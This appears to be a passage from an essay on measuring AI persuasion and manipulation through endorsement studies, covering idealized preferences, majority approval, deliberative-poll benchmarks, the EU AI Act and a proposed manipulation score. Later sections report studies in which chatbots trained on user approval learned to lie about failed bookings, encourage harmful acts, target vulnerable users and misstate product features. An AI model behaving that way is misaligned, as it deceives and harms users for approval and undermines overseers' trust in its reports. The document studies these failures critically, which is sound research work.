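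Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, want recommender systems to ask for consent before changing someone's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They criticize an earlier proposal to penalize a recommender for any shift in preferences that random recommendations wouldn't have caused. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that gradually changed his taste by showing him recipes would help him, but the penalty would discourage it.

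Ashton and Franklin also point out that a system could get around this standard by first changing people's standing preferences and then scrupulously respecting them. Ana's chatbot did this when it spent a year teaching her to defer to planners. They think such preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them.

Even a standing preference that nobody has tampered with can be a bad guide. Consider a woman in a strict religious community whose firmest rule is never to read anything by people who have left it. One of them has published bank records showing that the leader is stealing from the members, including her. An assistant that respects her rule won't mention the records, though she would be grateful to see them. Her rule locks her in as effectively as Bob's starting views locked him in. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak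 meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone has to weigh the two. People also can't have standing views about tactics they have never imagined.

### A better-informed version of the person

The woman in the religious community would want to see the bank records if she knew about them, which is a good reason to consult an idealized self. More generally, people's preferences rest partly on beliefs, some of which are false. Bob presumably enjoys conspiracy theories because he thinks they are true. Correcting his beliefs would remove his mistakes but keep his own values as the standard. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions are a modest version of this idea. More ambitious versions appeal to an imagined observer who knows everything and is calm and impartial.

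As with other hypothetical tests, someone has to infer what such an observer would say. Carroll and colleagues think this would require an accurate model of every bias in a person's behaviour, which nobody has. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how rational she is. If Ana clicks on every frightening story about hospitals, she may value being warned, or she may be unable to stop herself. A researcher has to make assumptions about which is true before saying what an ideal Ana would want.

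There may also be more than one ideal Ana. One version of her spends a month in a quiet room reading every study of surgical deaths. Another spends the month on the wards of the small hospital, sitting with patients and their families, and reads the same studies in the evenings. Both end up knowing the figures, but the first might dismiss the chatbot's story about the man who died as a crude trick, while the second might think it was the most honest part of the conversation. Each has a reasonable claim to be Ana at her best, yet they would disagree about whether the chatbot treated her acceptably.

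Giving both versions of Ana more information won't necessarily make them agree, because what each learned first affects how she understands the rest. Treating the calm version as the better judge isn't neutral. Franklin and colleagues observe that the usual conditions for idealizing someone, such as rational reflection, full information, no pressure and plenty of time, are meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If the researcher picks the conditions, her own values influence the verdict. Letting Ana pick them means deciding whether she should do so as she was before the chatbot or as she is after it, which is the question idealization was supposed to answer.

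Idealization remains useful when all the plausible idealized versions of a person agree. Every version of Bob who examined the evidence carefully would presumably discover that the theories are false, regardless of the order in which he read the evidence. When the versions disagree, as Ana's do, a researcher can report that the idealized standpoint gives no answer.

Full information can also mislead when a person wants not to know something. Suppose a man whose mother died of an inherited disease has decided not to find out whether he carries the gene. A fully informed version of him would already know. If he doesn't carry it, that version would be delighted for a chatbot to coax him into taking the test. But the real man made his decision without knowing the result, and he could reasonably object to the coaxing even after hearing the good news. If a chatbot somehow followed the wishes of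 people's fully informed selves, it might also coax only those without the gene, and the others could then infer from its silence that they carry it.

Researchers already use standards of this kind. Sharma and colleagues had language models rate Claude conversations for distorted value judgments, which they defined as changes in the user's sense of right and wrong that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". One sign was that the user adopted a confident moral verdict without thinking critically about it. A reader can often see that in a transcript, but it is much harder to infer a woman's authentic values from six messages she wrote while furious with her sister.

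### When seventy per cent approve

A health authority usually runs one chatbot for the whole region, so it may want to know what residents think as a group. Combining many answers also reduces the effect of some chance influences on each one, such as a bad mood on the day of the debriefing. Suppose 1,000 residents hear an accurate account of the chatbot, and 700 approve of how it influenced them while 300 object.

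The 700 can't approve on behalf of the 300. If Ana complains that the chatbot hid its purpose from her, her complaint isn't answered by her neighbour not minding when it did the same to him. The town may have to vote on the merger, because it will have either one hospital or two and everyone has to live with the result. It doesn't need to vote on how the chatbot talks to Ana. The chatbot could ask each resident at the start whether they want to hear arguments or only figures, and it could tell all of them what the authority wants.

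If approval is necessary for legitimacy, the chatbot influenced 700 people legitimately and 300 illegitimately, possibly with the same sentences. If approval is only evidence, the researcher should find out what the 300 have in common. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 residents are over 70, and 240 of them object, compared with 60 of the 700 younger residents. Overall approval is still 70%, but it is 20% among the older residents and 91% among the rest. Perhaps the chatbot frightened people who expect to need surgery soon. A majority verdict would hide the objections of the older residents, who have the most to complain about.

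In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias, though some feared a left-wing slant and some a Western or Eurocentric one. The other 82% weren't necessarily supporters, since some may not have raised the subject. But an authority that relies on majority approval should expect to override a minority who never wanted it to persuade them.

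When an influence has to be the same for everyone, as with a poster campaign, someone must decide how many objectors are too many. The approval rate can't determine that threshold, because it would be reasonable to accept more objections to a cheerful slogan than to a lie about a drug's side effects.

### People whom the belief harms

Influence can harm people other than the person influenced. Suppose a chatbot uses a few lurid but true stories to convince a landlord that young families damage flats. He learns how it persuaded him, thinks about it for a month, and approves of the influence. If a hundred other landlords do the same, the endorsement rate is 100%, but couples with small children can't find anywhere to live.

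The families can legitimately complain that the chatbot harmed them. This is different from complaining that it disrespected the landlord's judgment, which they are in no special position to know. A study that surveys only landlords can't detect harm to the families, so the researcher should not call the chatbot harmless just because the landlords were content. She could also debrief a group of families about what the chatbot did and report their answers separately.

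Giving them a veto would go too far, because true and important beliefs can also harm people. If a chatbot had accurately told the town that a factory was poisoning its river, the factory's owner would have lost money and objected. To give the families' objection more weight than his, we have to judge whether the harm was unfair, and we can't settle that by surveying who approves.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

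Some researchers look for a standard outside the person being influenced. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its opinions again. In the blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that an AI system should influence a user's views in much the way that taking part in such a poll would. People who disagree about taxes could accept this standard, because it requires them to agree only on what a fair process looks like.

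The team took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as tax, voting, energy and chatbots. It recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic with the model, and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, about 44% of the participants who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

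The proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic probably produced it.

However, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. It is less clear that the conversations themselves caused the increase, because the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls,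 but it barely changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which opponents in a discussion group rarely do.

A chatbot can also use bad methods to move people in the same direction as a poll. If deliberation had made Ana's town more favourable to the merger, a chatbot that won support for it by inventing death rates would have matched the poll too. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model might use faulty arguments or present only one side, so they want developers to run other tests alongside theirs. They also advise against training models to match the polls. They see a correlation of zero or below as a reason for concern but don't consider a perfect correlation ideal.

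Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, the data come only from the United States, and polls go out of date. An AI system might also inform people better than a poll did, and the difference would count against it on the benchmark.

The method compares averages, which is the larger difficulty for the question of standpoint. It can suggest that a model influences a population roughly as deliberation would, but it can't show how Ana would have changed in a discussion group, or whether she would mind what the chatbot did. Participants did rate how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they found the conversation. GPT-5 scored lower than the other models on most of these measures, although the team found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed opinions. Asking people what they think of a chatbot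 and comparing its effects with a poll can therefore give quite different results.

### The European Union's rule

The European Union's AI Act also applies an outside standard to influence. Franklin and colleagues quote the draft of its Article 5, which would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The final version, which has applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the system's aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

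The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, explain that all of these conditions must hold and distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Neither the Act nor the guidelines make the ban depend on whether the person later approves. If a chatbot tricks a man into a ruinous investment, the trick doesn't become legal because he later says he enjoyed the excitement.

A regulator has little choice but to use a test based on harm, because it must be able to stop a system that is likely to cause serious harm before anyone has been debriefed. Because harm to others counts, the rule can also protect people whom an endorsement study would never interview. But it doesn't cover a lot of influence. Ben's assistant deceived him with an invented crash review, but wearing a seat belt did him no harm. The authority's chatbot changed Ana's opinion of a hospital, and however strongly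 she objects to how it did so, the ban probably doesn't apply unless the change leads to significant harm to her or someone else.

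## What an endorsement score can measure

Regulators who compare chatbots, and developers who try to improve them, would find a single number convenient. An endorsement study could supply one. The researcher takes the people whose minds an AI system changed, tells them how it did so, and counts those who reject the way it influenced them:

manipulation score = (people the system moved who reject the influence after disclosure) ÷ (all the people the system moved)

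If a chatbot changes 200 people's minds and 70 of them reject its methods once they know about them, it scores 35%. A chatbot whose methods everyone accepts scores zero. The score measures whether people endorse the means of persuasion, so a woman who keeps her new opinion but objects to how the chatbot persuaded her counts as rejecting its methods.

### Finding the people the system moved

To calculate the score, a researcher has to know whose minds the system changed, and nobody can observe that. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with 26.8% when it only showed the sponsored book first. If persuasion pushed nobody away from sponsored books, then 26.8% of participants would have chosen one anyway, and persuasion accounts for the other 34.4 percentage points, or 56% of the sponsored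 choices. That is about 139 of the 247 people who chose a sponsored book under persuasion. The other 108 or so would have chosen one without it.

None of the 247 can tell which group they belong to. A woman who picked a sponsored thriller after the chatbot praised it can't repeat the conversation without the praise to see whether she would still choose it. Only 22.3% of participants in the persuasion condition reported any bias before the debriefing, although persuasion had changed the choices of an estimated 34%.

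The assumption may be false, since some people dislike a hard sell and may have avoided the book the chatbot was promoting. In that case the chatbot must have persuaded more people to reach the same total, so 56% is the lowest estimate these two rates allow. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that, with sampling error, the figure could be from 48% to 63%.

Suppose 90 of the 247 reject the chatbot's methods after disclosure. The score is 65% if all 90 are among the 139 people whose choice it changed, and zero if they are all among the 108 who would have picked a sponsored book anyway, but the researcher would see the same data in both cases.

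She could divide by all 247 without separating the groups, but that would make weaker persuasion look more respectful. When the chatbot had to persuade people without their noticing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, so by the same calculation persuasion explains only about 34% of those choices. If everyone the chatbot moved rejected its methods and nobody else did, the true rejection rate would be 100% in both conditions, but this method would give 56% for the hard sell and 34% for the subtle version.

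Belief ratings are also hard to interpret. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the condition, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, a benign one or none. Agreement with a related statement rose by an average of 3.3 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 22. If individual changes followed a bell curve with that spread, about 38% of ratings would rise by 10 points or more, but about 32% would do so even if the average change were zero. A ten-point rise is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot changed a particular person's belief, although some of the spread probably came from the chatbot, which pushed different participants in different directions.

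The researcher can avoid the problem by asking everyone who talked to the system to suppose that its methods had worked on them. But, as with Ana, people who are sure they resisted may judge those methods too generously.

### How much one answer reveals

Even if the researcher knows whom the system influenced, an answer helps her distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation only to the extent that people endorse the two at different rates. In the earlier invented example, people endorse 80% of acceptable influences and 60% of manipulative ones.

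With 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable influences, people endorse 140, of which 80 (57%) are acceptable, and reject 60, of which 20 (33%) are acceptable.

In this example, refusing to endorse an influence is stronger evidence about whether it was manipulative than endorsing it. Refusal is twice as common after manipulation as after acceptable influence, while endorsement is only a third more common after acceptable influence than after manipulation. Endorsement is weaker evidence because people here endorse most influence of either kind.

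Strong reactance would reverse this. The table shows two ways it could do so, again with invented numbers.

| | Endorse acceptable influence | Endorse manipulation | Chance it was acceptable, after endorsement | Chance it was acceptable, after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reactance | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Half of all endorsements become refusals | 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |
| Both rates fall by 40 points | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |

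If irritation turns half of all endorsements into refusals, an endorsement is as strong evidence as before, but a refusal is very weak evidence because people now refuse most things. If irritation instead lowers the endorsement rates for acceptable and unacceptable influence by 40 percentage points each, an endorsement becomes stronger evidence than a refusal, because people are twice as likely to endorse despite their irritation when the influence was acceptable.

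Even odds are also an unrealistic starting point for a widely used assistant. Sharma and colleagues rated fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations as having severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Suppose one influence in a thousand is manipulative and people respond as in the first row of the table. A refusal then doubles the odds of manipulation, raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. This result may justify reading the transcript, but not concluding that the assistant manipulated anyone.

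Asking many people about the same influence is more useful than asking one. With 200 people, the measured endorsement rate would usually fall within about 7 points of the true rate, close enough to distinguish 80% from 60%. But a larger sample doesn't remove the effect of reactance, because everyone reads the same irritating disclosure.

The researcher also has to measure the 80% and the 60%, which requires a set of influences she has already classified as acceptable or manipulative. That classification is the judgment she wanted to leave to the people influenced. She could use cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as an open advocate with accurate figures and a chatbot that invents medical evidence. But if 70% of residents then endorse the way the health authority's chatbot influenced them, the result falls halfway between her two reference points, and she is no closer to knowing which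 kind of influence it was.

### When a better manipulator scores lower

If the score is the percentage of persuaded people who reject a chatbot's methods, a chatbot can have a lower score than another and still leave more people feeling mistreated. For example, suppose two chatbots each talk to 500 people. A clumsy one changes 50 minds, and 30 of those people reject its methods, so it scores 60%. A skilful one changes 200 minds, and 60 of those people reject its methods, so it scores 30%.

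Dividing by all 500 people would correct the ranking, since the rates would then be 6% and 12%. But it wouldn't help with an even more skilful chatbot that changes 300 minds and also teaches people to admire persuasion, so that only 15 object. Its objection rate is 5% by the original formula and 3% by the corrected one, even though most of the approval it receives is manipulated endorsement.

A chatbot's skill at hiding its influence shouldn't lower the score by itself, because the debriefing reveals what the chatbot hid. But the debriefing can only describe a tactic that someone has found. In the book experiment, flat descriptions were among the tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book, but the two human annotators agreed least about them (a kappa of 0.67, compared with an average of 0.87 across all tactics). A researcher could easily leave this tactic out of the debriefing,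 and participants would then approve of an account of the conversation that omitted one of its most effective tactics.

The experiment doesn't show that skilful manipulators win more endorsement. When the models were told to be subtle, fewer people noticed bias (14.6%, down from 22.3%), but the share keeping their book still fell by 5.2 points after the debriefing, the same drop as after the hard sell. The subtle models also persuaded fewer people, and an analysis attributes just over half of that loss to changes in tactics. For example, the models had been tying sponsored books to the reader's own tastes far more often than other books, but this gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 33. A more capable model might be able to stay subtle without becoming less persuasive. For now, the worry that skill lowers the score rests on an argument about what the formula rewards.

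### Training a system to win approval

The problem gets worse if a developer trains a system on the score, since the system can raise approval without treating people better. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested a simpler version of this, training on ratings that users give during a conversation.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and generated 128,000 opening situations in four kinds of conversation. Other language models played the users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team's summary, explains that the simulated user rated each reply from its own perspective on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated especially good conversations as a thumbs up and especially bad ones as a thumbs down, trained the chatbot on them,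 and repeated the process with the new version.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned harmful ways to please people:

- In therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, including drug use and violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
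- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An endorsement study could easily miss this. A random sample of 500 users would include about ten of the vulnerable ones, and if they were pleased with how the chatbot treated them, their ratings would raise its score.

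Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some cases. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings but made it more likely to steer people away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model's results were indistinguishable from the original's.

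The users were all simulated, and the researchers describe some of their feedback as unrealistic. For instance, in the conversations about trying something harmful, users who went ahead always had a good experience, which improved their later ratings. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen with real people.

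The simulated users also gave their ratings without disclosure. A person who had just learned that her flight was never booked would be unlikely to give the chatbot a thumbs up. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related remedy by collecting feedback after showing evaluators what would follow from the chatbot's advice. In one setting, a chatbot helped a simulated customer choose among three products. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a feature the customer needed scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

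When the chatbot learned from immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. One model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and value rose together. Liang and colleagues also report better purchases and higher satisfaction in a study with human participants.

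The remedy works because a model can simulate the outcome without access to what the chatbot told the customer. Exaggerating a television's resolution can't improve the simulated picture, so the chatbot gains nothing by it. If a debriefing exposes the lie, it should weaken the incentive to lie for a similar reason.

But the calculation by Liang and colleagues assumes that the customer wants the same things before and after the conversation, so it offers no protection against a chatbot that changes what people want. In another version of Alice's request for help with healthy eating, Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant trained on her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her health worries pleases her more than reminding her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy diet. She ends up satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Even if a researcher explained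 all this to her, she might still thank the assistant for helping her relax.

More recent evidence suggests that ordinary training signals don't reliably prevent such influence. Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but on artificial prompts it sometimes preferred replies with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers also found that, among conversations Claude users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to increase, particularly after May 2025. They don't know why, but the people who submit ratings may have changed.

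A developer could keep endorsement out of training and use it only to check finished systems. This removes most of the pressure to optimize for approval, but a developer that builds ten versions and releases the one with the most approval is still selecting for it. Having an outside auditor test only the released version, with questions the developer hasn't seen, would make it harder for the developer to optimize for the score.

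### Four results instead of one score

Researchers can still learn a good deal from endorsement if they report it alongside other measures without combining them. A useful report would include at least belief shift, the accuracy of the system's claims, outcome endorsement and means endorsement.

Evidence suggests that such measures are not interchangeable. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations in nine ways, using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. Direct predictions of belief change from four language models had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, which are still too weak to replace asking people. The two measures used by Akbulut and colleagues also gave different results in public policy.

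Each measure needs some care:

- Belief shift should be the difference from a comparison group, along with the spread of individual changes.
- Accuracy should include a separate count of claims that nobody can check. In the book experiment's hard sell, plainly false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others, but praise that was plausible and unverifiable was 43 points more common.
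- Both endorsement rates should come with the number of withdrawals and denials, and with a breakdown by group.

Three hypothetical systems show what a reader could learn from such a report. The first is an adviser that openly argues for its view with accurate figures. The second makes up evidence, and the third is a companion that spends months teaching people to welcome its guidance.

| | Open adviser | Adviser that invents evidence | Companion |
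|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift beyond the comparison group | 12 points | 19 points | 12 points |
| Checkable claims that were accurate | 96% | 61% | 95% |
| Glad to hold the new view | 78% | 75% | 88% |
| Accept how the system influenced them | 74% | 38% | 86% |

People are about equally glad of the views they got from the two advisers, so outcome endorsement alone would not reveal the invented evidence. Accuracy and means endorsement both reveal it. Combining the three measures into one number would require deciding how much weight to give accuracy relative to approval, and the data don't determine that weight. Averaging the three percentages would put the companion first at 90%, ahead of the open adviser at 83%.

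Readers can't tell from the table what the companion did, either. To detect it, the researcher would need to have asked people what they thought of such guidance before they received it, and to report those answers beside the 86%.
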